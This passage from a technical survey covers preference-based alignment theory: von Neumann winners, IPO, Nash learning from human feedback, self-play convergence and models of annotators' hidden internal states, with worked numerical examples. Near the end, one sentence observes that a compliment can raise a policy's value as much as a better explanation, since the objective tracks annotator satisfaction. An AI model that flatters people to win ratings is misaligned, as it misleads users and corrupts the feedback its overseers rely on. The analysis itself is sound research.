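The Borda score breaks the tie in favor of A. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model also ranks A first, giving it a reward of 0.41 and the others 0. The model then predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, though A wins only 40% of those comparisons. A policy trained to maximize this reward, with no KL penalty, would always produce A and would lose 60% of comparisons to a policy that always produced C.

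Dudík and colleagues proposed a different answer, the von Neumann winner. This is a probability mix of responses that wins at least half the time against any single response. To find it here, let $p$, $q$ and $s$ be the probabilities of A, B and C. A response compared with itself wins half the time, so only the margins above or below one half matter. The mix must satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & -0.3q + 0.1s \ge 0,\\
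\text{against B:}\quad & \phantom{-}0.3p - 0.2s \ge 0,\\
\text{against C:}\quad & -0.1p + 0.2q \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

For example, B's margin against A is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.3 and C's is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.1, which gives the first line.

All three lines must equal zero. If two copies of the mix play each other, each wins half the time, so the three margins, weighted by $p$, $q$ and $s$, add up to zero. Since none of them is negative, any response with positive probability must have a margin of zero. All three responses have positive probability. If the mix left one out, one of the remaining two would beat the other, so the mix would have to put all its probability on the stronger one to avoid a negative margin. But the stronger one loses to the response that was left out.

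The first line now gives $s = 3q$ and the third gives $p = 2q$. Since the probabilities sum to one, $6q = 1$, so the mix plays A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Against A, for instance, it wins

$$\tfrac13(0.5) + \tfrac16(0.2) + \tfrac12(0.6) = 0.5.$$

It also wins exactly half the time against B and against C.

A von Neumann winner exists for every table of preferences. This follows from a game in which two players each secretly choose a response, and the player whose response the annotator prefers wins. Von Neumann proved that each player in such a game has a mix of responses that guarantees at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The players are in identical positions, so that value is an even chance of winning, and the mix that guarantees it is a von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only von Neumann winner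 is the mix that chooses it with probability 1.

The von Neumann winner also handles duplicates better than the Borda score does. Suppose the developer adds two copies of C to the example. B beats each of the three copies 70% of the time, so its Borda score rises to 0.575, while A's falls to 0.50 and C's becomes 0.475. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons between every pair of texts would now rank B first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The von Neumann winner still chooses A one third of the time and B one sixth, and the three copies of C share the remaining half. This matters because language models often produce several nearly identical responses.

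*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) cites a stronger result from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions: only the von Neumann winner satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters lead to the same mix, combining the groups leads to that mix too. Composition-consistency is a general form of the requirement about duplicates. The Borda score satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency.

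The von Neumann winner also has less attractive properties. C gets the largest share in the example even though its Borda score ties for last, because each response's share depends on the margin between the other two. If A improved and beat B 90% of the time instead of 80%, A's share would fall from 1/3 to 2/7 and C's would rise to 4/7, because B would be weaker and there would be less need to guard against it. Dudík and colleagues also construct a table of five options in which the option with the most majority wins and the highest Borda score gets zero probability.

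The von Neumann winner can also serve a minority of annotators badly. In the earlier example of a one-line answer competing with two longer ones, it always produces the one-line answer, which 45% of annotators like least.

When the target is a mix of options, regret can be defined without a single best option. Dudík and colleagues define it by comparing the learner's choices with the fixed alternative that would have done best against them. A learner that always plays A accumulates regret, because C would have beaten it 60% of the time, while one that draws from the von Neumann winner has none on average. Their simplest algorithm runs two bandit learners against each other. One picks the first option in each duel, the other picks the second, and each receives a reward when its option wins. This works, but the algorithm's memory and running time grow in proportion to the number of policies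 it considers.

### When each option is a sequence of actions

A bandit learner gets feedback after each choice. In reinforcement learning, feedback often comes after many steps, as when a robot cleans a kitchen or a language model uses a series of tools to complete a task. Researchers call the full record of situations and actions a trajectory. An annotator can compare two trajectories without saying which steps made one better.

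Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study this kind of feedback but keep a hidden reward. Their learner runs two policies in each episode and finds out which trajectory the annotator prefers. They assume that a trajectory $\tau$ has the score

$$s(\tau) = \langle \phi(\tau), w^*\rangle,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ features that the learner already knows, such as energy used or dishes broken, and $w^*$ contains their unknown weights. Preferences between trajectories then follow the Bradley-Terry model.

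The score can depend on the whole trajectory, rather than being a sum of rewards for individual steps. For example, it can penalize a robot more for breaking a second dish than for breaking the first, so the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. This is more general than most reinforcement learning theory allows, but each trajectory still has a single score, so preferences between trajectories cannot form cycles.

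The algorithm estimates the weights from past comparisons and keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in those weights. It then runs the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain, to make each comparison as informative as possible. If the effects of actions on the environment are known in advance, regret grows roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, with further factors for the size of the scores. Average regret per episode therefore halves when the algorithm runs four times as long. If the algorithm must also learn these effects, regret also depends on the number of possible situations and actions.

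The bound also worsens when the choices are too easy for annotators. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large score gaps, so the win rate barely changes as the gap grows, which makes the gap's size hard to estimate. Pacchiano and colleagues measure this flatness by the inverse of the curve's slope, which is 4 for equal scores but about 150 at a gap of five points.

They also define the probability that one policy beats another as the logistic function of the difference between their average scores. This can differ from how often one policy's trajectories would win. Suppose a risky policy scores 10 in 30% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while a safe policy always scores 1. The averages are 3 and 1, so the formula gives the risky policy an 88% chance of winning. If annotators compared actual runs, it would win only about 49% of the time. The policy with the highest expected score can therefore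 lose most of its duels even when a true score exists.

Wang and colleagues state that this conflict disappears if preferences come from a reward and the environment contains no randomness, because the optimal policy is then also the von Neumann winner. A language model that writes a single response meets the second condition, since adding a word to a text has a predictable result, but a model that searches the web or talks to a user doesn't meet it.

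### Turning duels into ordinary reinforcement learning

Pacchiano and colleagues built a special algorithm for comparisons and left preferences without an underlying reward to future work. Wang and colleagues took up both kinds of preference and asked whether existing algorithms would do. For reward-based preferences their answer is yes. They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the annotators, which works as follows:

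1. The interface records one trajectory to serve as a fixed reference.
2. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks whether all reward functions that fit the data so far roughly agree on its value relative to the reference.
3. If they agree, it returns that value without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, annotators compare the new trajectory with the reference many times. The interface converts the win rate into a reward difference and discards reward functions that no longer fit.

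The algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with ordinary rewards. The number of questions annotators must answer depends on how complicated the reward function can be rather than on how long training lasts.

This requires the true reward to belong to a known class of functions. The learner must also know the link function, and its slope must stay above some positive minimum. Wang and colleagues show why the link function matters with three outcomes in which the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. A logistic link fits these rates with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight-line segments fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now compare getting the second outcome for certain with a gamble that has a 61% chance of the first and a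 39% chance of the third. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other, so the best choice changes although the comparison data are identical. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the certain outcome better under both links.)

The slope condition also means that the problem would be unsolvable if annotators were perfectly consistent. If they always choose the better outcome, we can learn from their choices how the outcomes rank, but not how large the gaps between them are. Nobody could then tell whether an even chance of the best and worst outcomes is preferable to a certainty of the middle one. The method therefore needs annotators to make errors that follow a known pattern.

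The method also treats repeated comparisons of the same two trajectories as independent. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt a similar assumption for rankings of many items, finding it improbable that one person would independently rank several copies of the same pair. A developer could ask different people instead, but the method would then assume that they all share one reward. It also does not allow for an annotator whose answers depend on an internal state such as mood.

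Long tasks can also make the bound on the number of questions very large, because the bound grows with the inverse square of the logistic function's minimum slope. If total reward can range up to the number of steps $H$, that slope shrinks exponentially with $H$. At a reward gap of 10, it is about 0.000045. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a less demanding condition would avoid this problem, but they don't prove it.

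### General preferences lead to a game

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner among policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't apply directly, because a trajectory has no fixed reward. In the cyclic example, A is worth 0.8 against B and 0.4 against C, so its value depends on the opposing policy.

Wang and colleagues therefore turn the problem into a Markov game, in which players act over several steps and their actions change the situation. Each of two players acts in a separate copy of the original environment and sees only that copy. Only the payoff links the copies. It is the probability that an annotator prefers the first player's trajectory to the second's. They show that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone, each player's policy is a von Neumann winner for the original problem.

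This is easiest to solve when preferences depend only on how things end, such as whether the kitchen is clean. Each player can then run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that change unpredictably from one episode to the next. Each comparison gives feedback to both players, with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. In an environment with a small, finite set of situations and actions, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many comparisons. For very large environments with a certain linear structure, the upper bound on comparisons grows with the seventh power of the required precision, so halving the error could take 128 times as many. This bound comes from one existing algorithm, and a better algorithm might lower it.

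When preferences depend on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues adapt a different algorithm, which keeps every model of the environment and of the annotators' preferences that fits the data reasonably well. The learner must start with a class of possible preference functions that includes the true one. It no longer has to assume a reward, but without some assumption about what preferences can look like, it could not generalize from the pairs it has seen to new ones.

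The paper concludes that learning from preferences may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is well supported for reward-based preferences under the stated conditions. For general preferences, the conclusion is weaker, because it means only that known methods for games are enough. Whether an ordinary single-player algorithm could find the von Neumann winner remains open.

### Can a mix be the answer for one user?

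A mix can seem like an odd solution because a user who asks one question receives only one response. The von Neumann winner's guarantee of winning half the time holds on average over its random choices, before anyone knows which response it will produce. If it happens to produce B in the cyclic example, annotators would have preferred A 80% of the time, and the user doesn't benefit from the chance that the policy could have produced C instead.

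A partial reply is that ordinary RLHF also produces a mix, because a policy is a probability distribution. With the fitted rewards above, equal starting probabilities and a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy would produce A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each. That policy would lose to A in about 56% of comparisons. Since both approaches randomize, the objection is a reason to prefer one only if the developer plans to give everyone the same response.

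A developer who does plan to do that has good reason to choose A. Each response loses to some rival, but A's worst loss rate is 60%, compared with 70% for C and 80% for B. The von Neumann winner's advantage is an average over many draws, so it matters more to a company that answers millions of questions than to someone choosing one text to publish.

Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution might seem a "disconcerting" winner, but say that in practice it rarely spreads over many options. Among more than a million tables sampled from their search data, no von Neumann winner included more than five options, and the vast majority included one or three. But those tables came from a limited set of ranking methods and simulated clicks, whereas a language model can choose among an enormous number of possible responses.

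In the contextual version of the problem, the learner sees information about the user before choosing a response. Suppose 40% of users rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The von Neumann winner chooses A and C with probability 0.4 each and B with probability 0.2, so a user from the largest group is as likely to get their least favorite response as their favorite. But if the policy can tell which group a user belongs to, it no longer needs to randomize, because that user's favorite is a Condorcet winner and the policy can produce it every time.

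This works when cycles come from disagreement between people with fixed rankings. The three rates in that population add up to 2.0, the most that any such population can produce. In the original example they add up to 2.1, so disagreement alone could not have caused that cycle. If one person's preferences form a cycle, knowing more about that person doesn't remove it, and whichever response the policy gives, the person would usually prefer another.

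## Training a language model on preferences as a game

Most dueling bandit algorithms choose from a fixed list of options. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, and developers train it by adjusting its parameters, so the dueling approach has to be adapted. Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed a training objective, ΨPO, that uses preference probabilities directly (*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, 2024). Standard RLHF is a special case of ΨPO, which makes it easier to see what RLHF rewards.

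### The ΨPO objective

For each prompt, ΨPO looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is a fixed source of opposing responses, usually the model that generated the responses in the dataset. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much a given win rate is worth.

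Suppose $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of winning. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over the opposing responses gives $r(y)$ minus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective is then the same as RLHF's, and DPO has the same optimal policy. Both methods therefore maximize the average log-odds of winning rather than the probability of winning.

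Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds about one point, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. If annotators always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy never produces $y'$, however heavily the developer weights the KL penalty. Recorded preferences are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer $y$, three randomly chosen annotators will all pick it 51% of the time.

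Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF partly escapes this problem because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the fitted gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(p(y \succ \mu)/\beta\big),$$

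where $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against responses from $\mu$. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always keeps some influence. The table compares the two choices of $\Psi$ for two responses that start out equally likely and appear equally often in the data. The weights $\beta$ differ so that the two columns roughly agree at moderate win rates.

| Rate at which annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ | How many times as likely the best policy makes $y$: log-odds, $\beta = 1$ | The same for IPO, $\beta = 0.2$ |
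|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11.6 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 12.2 |

Like DPO, IPO can train on recorded pairs without a reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, which is equivalent to

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

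DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead over the other grows, but IPO's loss rises again once that lead has grown by more than $1/(2\beta)$. If 80% of the labels favor one response and 20% favor the other, the two sets of labels push the lead in opposite directions, and IPO's average loss is lowest when the first response's lead has grown by 60% of $1/(2\beta)$.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a policy can reach the target and still favor the losing response, because the target is relative to the starting model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target margin is 1. If the starting model made the losing response 7.4 times as likely as the winning one, a policy that hits the target exactly still makes the losing response 2.7 times as likely.

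IPO doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, but it still gives each response a single score, its average win rate against responses drawn from $\mu$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an explicit formula for how IPO's solution depends on $\mu$. The effect can be large when preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example, where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. A has the highest score if the opposing responses are an equal mix of all three. C has the highest score if 80% of them are A and the rest are split equally between B and C, and B does if 60% are C and the rest are split equally between A and B.

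### Letting the opponent adapt

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the fixed source with a second policy that also tries to win. Munos and colleagues first train a preference model. They suggest starting with a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and says which is better, then training it further on human comparisons. The preference model's probabilities become the payoffs in a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The first player's payoff is

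$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average rate at which $\pi$'s responses beat those of $\pi'$. Each player pays for its own distance from the starting model, and the payment goes to the opponent. This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. With $\beta = 0$, an equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

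No other policy beats the equilibrium policy once the penalties are included, but one can win more than half of the raw comparisons against it. In the cyclic example, if the three responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.438, 0.196 and 0.366, whereas the von Neumann winner uses 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A policy that always produced A would beat the equilibrium in 52% of comparisons, but it is much further from the starting model, so the penalties reduce its payoff to about 0.42.

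The game can also lead to a different policy from reward maximization when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. An unrestricted policy should always produce the second response under either objective. But if the policy must produce the first response twice as often as the second, the highest expected reward is 0.73, which comes from producing the first two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time. Always producing the third response gives an expected reward of only 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with that mix. Real policies are also restricted, because a network's parameters affect many responses at once.

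### One update of Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. The "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a probability distribution in small steps and penalize each step by how far it moves. Suppose that in the cyclic example the current policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The starting model gave all three the same probability, the KL weight is $\beta = 0.1$ and the step size is $\eta = 2$. One update has three steps:

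1. Mix the current policy with the starting model. The mixture is geometric: for each response, the algorithm raises the current probability to the power $1-\eta\beta = 0.8$, multiplies it by the starting probability to the power $\eta\beta = 0.2$, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives 0.725, 0.137 and 0.137.
2. Use the preference model to find each response's win rate against the mixture. A wins 52.7% of the time, B 31.0% and C 54.5%.
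3. Multiply each probability in the mixture by $e^{\eta \times \text{win rate}}$ and rescale. The new policy is 0.758, 0.093 and 0.149.

C gains probability because it beats A, which the current policy overuses. If the algorithm had used the current policy instead of the mixture, both as the starting point and as the opponent, the same step would have raised A's probability to 0.825.

The mixture pulls every update back toward the starting model, which is how Nash-MD applies the KL penalty. It also serves as the opponent. Ordinary mirror descent uses it only for the pull and measures win rates against the current policy. Using the mixture for both lets Munos and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates, with steps that shrink on a set schedule, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

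$$\frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}.$$

The Nash-MD bound doesn't depend on how rare any response is under the starting model, unlike the known guarantee for ordinary mirror descent. This matters because language models give most responses minuscule probabilities. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 8,000 updates. The proof also assumes that the algorithm knows the win rates exactly and can adjust each response's probability separately.

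Neither is possible with a real language model, so the practical version samples one response from the current policy and another from the mixture. The preference model's probability that the first response wins, minus one half, then serves as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The developer can also set the weight of the mixture directly, so that the opponent is anywhere from the starting model, as in IPO with $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, to the current policy.

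### Self-play with a single policy

Playing against the current policy is called self-play. In general, solving a game requires a learner for each player, like the two bandit learners that Dudík and colleagues ran against each other. A preference game needs only one learner because its two sides are interchangeable. If $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ 60% of the time, then $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ 40% of the time. If both players start with the same policy and use the same update rule, they have the same win rates in every round, so their policies stay identical and the developer can train one copy.

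Swamy and colleagues used this in SPO (2024). *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SPO as one no-regret learner whose reward is the win rate of its own responses. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner does almost as well as the best fixed response would have done against the same opponents.

A short argument shows why this leads to an equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. A policy always wins half of its comparisons with itself, so the learner's average reward is exactly one half. If its average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon$, every response $y$ must satisfy

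$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \succ \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac12 + \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the rate at which $y$ beats a mixture policy, which picks one of $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_T$ at random and uses it to respond. No response beats this mixture much more than half the time, so the mixture is close to a von Neumann winner. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also describes SPO's guarantee as applying to the uniform mixture of all its policies.

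IPO also becomes a form of self-play if both responses in each comparison come from the current policy instead of an old dataset, because the opponent then changes as the policy does. Munos and colleagues note that this online version of IPO approximates the equilibrium.

### Representing cycles at linear cost

All these methods need win rates. A network that reads two responses together can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair takes a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of responses. Its output can also change when the two responses are swapped. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with the General Preference Model, which reads each response once and turns it into an embedding, a short list of numbers.

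In the simplest version each response gets two numbers. If $y$ has the embedding $v = (v_1, v_2)$ and $y'$ has $w = (w_1, w_2)$, the score for $y$ against $y'$ is

$$s(y \succ y') = \langle Rv, w\rangle = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probability that annotators prefer $y$ is $\sigma(s)$. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add up to one. Larger embeddings consist of several such pairs of numbers, and the total score is the sum of the pairs' scores.

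If we draw the embeddings as arrows from the origin, the matrix $R$ turns an arrow by 90 degrees. One response beats another if the shortest turn from the first arrow to the second is counterclockwise. Three arrows of length 1 at 0°, 120° and 240° therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. Changing the lengths and angles gives other cycles. The embeddings $(1, 0)$ for A, $(0, 1.386)$ for B and $(-0.611, -0.405)$ for C reproduce the earlier example:

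$$
\begin{aligned}
s(A \succ B) &= 1(1.386) - 0(0) = 1.386, & \sigma(1.386) &= 0.80,\\
s(B \succ C) &= 0(-0.405) - 1.386(-0.611) = 0.847, & \sigma(0.847) &= 0.70,\\
s(C \succ A) &= -0.611(0) - (-0.405)(1) = 0.405, & \sigma(0.405) &= 0.60.
\end{aligned}
$$

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which each response's embedding consists of its reward $r$ and a constant shared by all responses, for example $(r, 1)$. The score is then the difference between the two rewards. All the arrows end on one horizontal line above the origin, so they cannot surround the origin as the arrows in a cycle do.

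Ranking 1,000 responses now takes 1,000 runs of the network. The model still needs a score for every pair, but each score takes only a few multiplications. Zhang and colleagues prove that embeddings of $2k$ numbers can exactly represent any table of log-odds for $k$ responses. With embeddings of a fixed size, a large enough set of responses can have preferences that the model can't reproduce. The network also embeds each response separately, which could make it harder to detect, say, that two answers disagree on one date.

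### Why the final policy matters

SPO's guarantee covers the average of all its policies, which can be good even if no individual policy is. Suppose that in training on the cyclic example, the policy always gave A during one third of the rounds, always B during one sixth and always C during one half. The average would be the von Neumann winner, but the always-A, always-B and always-C policies would each lose to some rival, 60%, 80% and 70% of the time respectively. Self-play can behave somewhat like this, since a policy that favors A makes C attractive, C makes B attractive, and B makes A attractive again.

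To deploy the average, a developer would have to store every policy from training and choose one at random for each prompt. Averaging the networks' parameters takes less storage but doesn't average their response probabilities. Developers normally deploy the last policy that training produced, so they need a last-iterate guarantee, meaning that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Nash-MD has such a guarantee, but for the equilibrium of the game with KL penalties. A developer who wants the von Neumann winner must reduce $\beta$, and the bound above grows with $1/\beta^2$.

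*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a last-iterate guarantee without a KL penalty. The guarantee is for optimistic multiplicative weights, a self-play algorithm that first updates its policy using the last round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. It then replaces this provisional update with one based on the new win rates. Adjusting to the opponent's expected next move dampens the circling.

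The measure of error is the duality gap, which here is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against the policy exceeds one half. After an initial period, the bound on this error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, so a fixed number of extra rounds is enough to halve it. To halve its error bound, ordinary mirror descent needs about four times as many rounds in total, and its guarantee covers only the average policy.

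The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The cyclic example meets this condition, but a game with a Condorcet winner doesn't, because its only equilibrium always uses that response. Chen and colleagues call the assumption natural, but it is hard to accept for a language model's full range of responses, because every response would have to win exactly half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy, and gibberish would not. The assumption is more plausible for a shortlist of good responses. Even then, the initial period can be long, because the bound on its length typically grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability, so halving that probability makes the bound 64 times as large.

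*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the KL penalty and proves last-iterate convergence for another form of mirror descent. It guarantees faster convergence when the payoffs are closer to a sum of separate terms for the two responses. The guarantee is weaker for cyclic preferences, which depart from that structure and are where a game formulation is most needed.

### Responses that training never sees

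Most of these convergence results assume that the algorithm already has the preference table. In practice, it learns about a response only when the policy produces that response and it is compared with another. In the cyclic example, if the policy never produced C, the comparisons would show A beating B 80% of the time, and training would converge on A. The policy would then lose 60% of comparisons against C.

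Nan and colleagues show that self-play doesn't reliably solve this problem. They construct a game in which the number of samples a standard iterative method needs can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the method could collect 1.8 billion samples and still have at least a 90% chance of being far from equilibrium. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same formula gives almost no useful bound, so the result matters mainly when the KL penalty is weak.

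Their remedy, ENPO, trains a second policy to look for opponents that expose gaps in the data. The algorithm compares this explorer's responses with those of earlier policies. It then updates the main policy, with an extra term that favors the main policy's recent responses and keeps the exploration from making training unstable. ENPO removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. The proof assumes a finite set of possible policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly every intermediate update. It also assumes a limit on how much any two policies can disagree about a response. The version for real language models replaces the search for opponents with a cheaper approximation, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

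*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and solves the game when a user sends a prompt. The simplest method samples $N$ responses, compares every pair with a preference model and draws the answer from the equilibrium over those $N$ responses. A second method uses self-play on the same responses and returns the average policy, which is easy to store because it is a list of $N$ probabilities.

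With enough samples, the duality gap is at most three times the product of the preference model's typical error and a coverage factor for the first method, and five times that product for the second. The coverage factor is large when the starting model rarely produces some responses, because a rival could specialize in them. If one response has a probability of one in a million, the factor is at least a million, and the bound is useful only if the preference model is almost perfect. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee is most useful when the starting model already produces all the serious candidates reasonably often.

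### Narrow majorities

The equilibrium also depends on who made the comparisons in the table. Munos and colleagues argue that it changes more smoothly with the population than the result of reward maximization does. In their example, three equal groups of people have preferences that together form a cycle, and the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives each response a probability of one third. If one group shrinks by three percentage points and the others grow equally, the probabilities become about 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty would always choose one response, and would switch to another if the same group grew instead.

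But the equilibrium can change just as abruptly when there is no cycle. If there are only two responses and 51% of annotators prefer A, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always produces A. If support for A falls to 49%, it always produces B. A KL penalty makes this change gradual. With 51% support for A and both responses equally likely at the start, the equilibrium produces A 52.5% of the time when the penalty's strength $\beta$ is 0.1, 73% when it is 0.01 and almost always when it is 0.001. How much of the policy's output suits the minority therefore depends on $\beta$, which developers usually choose for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent.

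A developer also can't easily tell whether the true rate is above or below 50%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split takes about 10,000 independent comparisons. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem "fragile consensus". Their method assumes that the true table is within some distance of the estimated one and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over all such tables and all rival policies.

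For example, suppose the developer estimates that 51% of people prefer A, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 53%. Ignoring the KL penalty, always producing A guarantees a win rate of at least 49%, while producing A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time guarantees at least 49.25%. The improvement is tiny, but the policy no longer depends entirely on a majority preferring A, which might not be the case.

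Finding the exact worst case can be computationally intractable, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier game whose value, apart from small technical adjustments, is never higher than that of the robust problem. They prove convergence only for the average policy, which brings back the storage problem, and only when the KL penalty and the penalty for altering the table are together large enough.

The protection also depends on how much error the developer allows for. If 51% of annotators prefer A but only 45% of users do, the allowed distance, as Ahmed and colleagues measure it, must be about nine times as large as in the example. More comparisons from the same annotators would make the 51% estimate more precise but wouldn't show that the users disagree.

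## When the annotator's internal state is hidden from the learner

Training a policy as a game drops the assumption that each response has a score. A less drastic option is to keep the score but let it depend on the annotator's internal state as well as the text. Someone reading a long answer may be confused by the second paragraph and relieved by the third, and each reaction affects how they respond to the next part. The learner sees the text and the rating but not the reactions. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem as reinforcement learning with partially observed reward-states (PORRL), citing neuroscience research on hidden states that shape how people perceive and act.

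### Rewards that depend on a hidden state

In PORRL, a policy takes $H$ actions in each episode. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the state $s_h$ at step $h$ is the text so far. The model adds several elements to ordinary reinforcement learning:

- The internal state $u_h$ is a condition of the annotator, such as frustration, amusement or confidence that the text is going somewhere sensible.
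- The generator $w_h$ gives the probabilities of the next internal state. They can depend on the whole text and on every earlier internal state, so irritation from the first paragraph can return in the tenth.
- The reward $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$ depends on the text, the internal state and the action.
- The feedback times $\mathcal{H}_p$ are the $p$ steps at which the annotator gives feedback. In standard RLHF there is only one, at the end.

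The annotator's feedback can take two forms. Cardinal feedback is a judgment of one response alone, such as a thumbs up. Its average is $\sigma_h(r_h)$, where $\sigma_h$ is a link function. With dueling feedback, the probability that the annotator prefers the first response is

$$\sigma_h(r_{h,1} - r_{h,2}).$$

PORRL drops the assumption that an annotator always reacts to a text in the same way. Unlike a general preference model, it keeps the reward, since the dueling formula still subtracts one reward from another. If the text fully determines the internal state, each response has one score at each feedback time, so comparisons made at that time cannot form a cycle.

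Cycles can return if the internal state varies at random. The earlier four dice that beat one another in a circle give an example. Suppose each response has its own die, and the annotator's mood varies independently for each response, so that the response's reward is three times a roll of its die. With a logistic link, each response then beats the next about 64% of the time, and the last beats the first about as often.

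The learner's goal is the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}_p} r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)\Big].$$

Since the learner never observes $u_h$, it cannot learn the generator directly. Kausik and colleagues replace the generator with a function $g_h$ that gives the probability of each internal state based only on the text and actions so far, and prove that this does not change any policy's value. Suppose a condescending first paragraph irritates 60% of annotators, and a clear second paragraph adds 2 points for calm annotators and none for irritated ones. To compare policies, the learner only needs the average value of a clear paragraph after a condescending one, which is 0.8.

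This example also shows how an internal state differs from much of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied. An annotator's income or instructions are fixed before the annotator starts reading, but the policy's text can change the annotator's mood, so the model can represent a rude opening that spoils a good explanation. It also means a compliment can raise a policy's value just as a better explanation can, because the objective depends only on the annotator's satisfaction.

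### A lock with four digits

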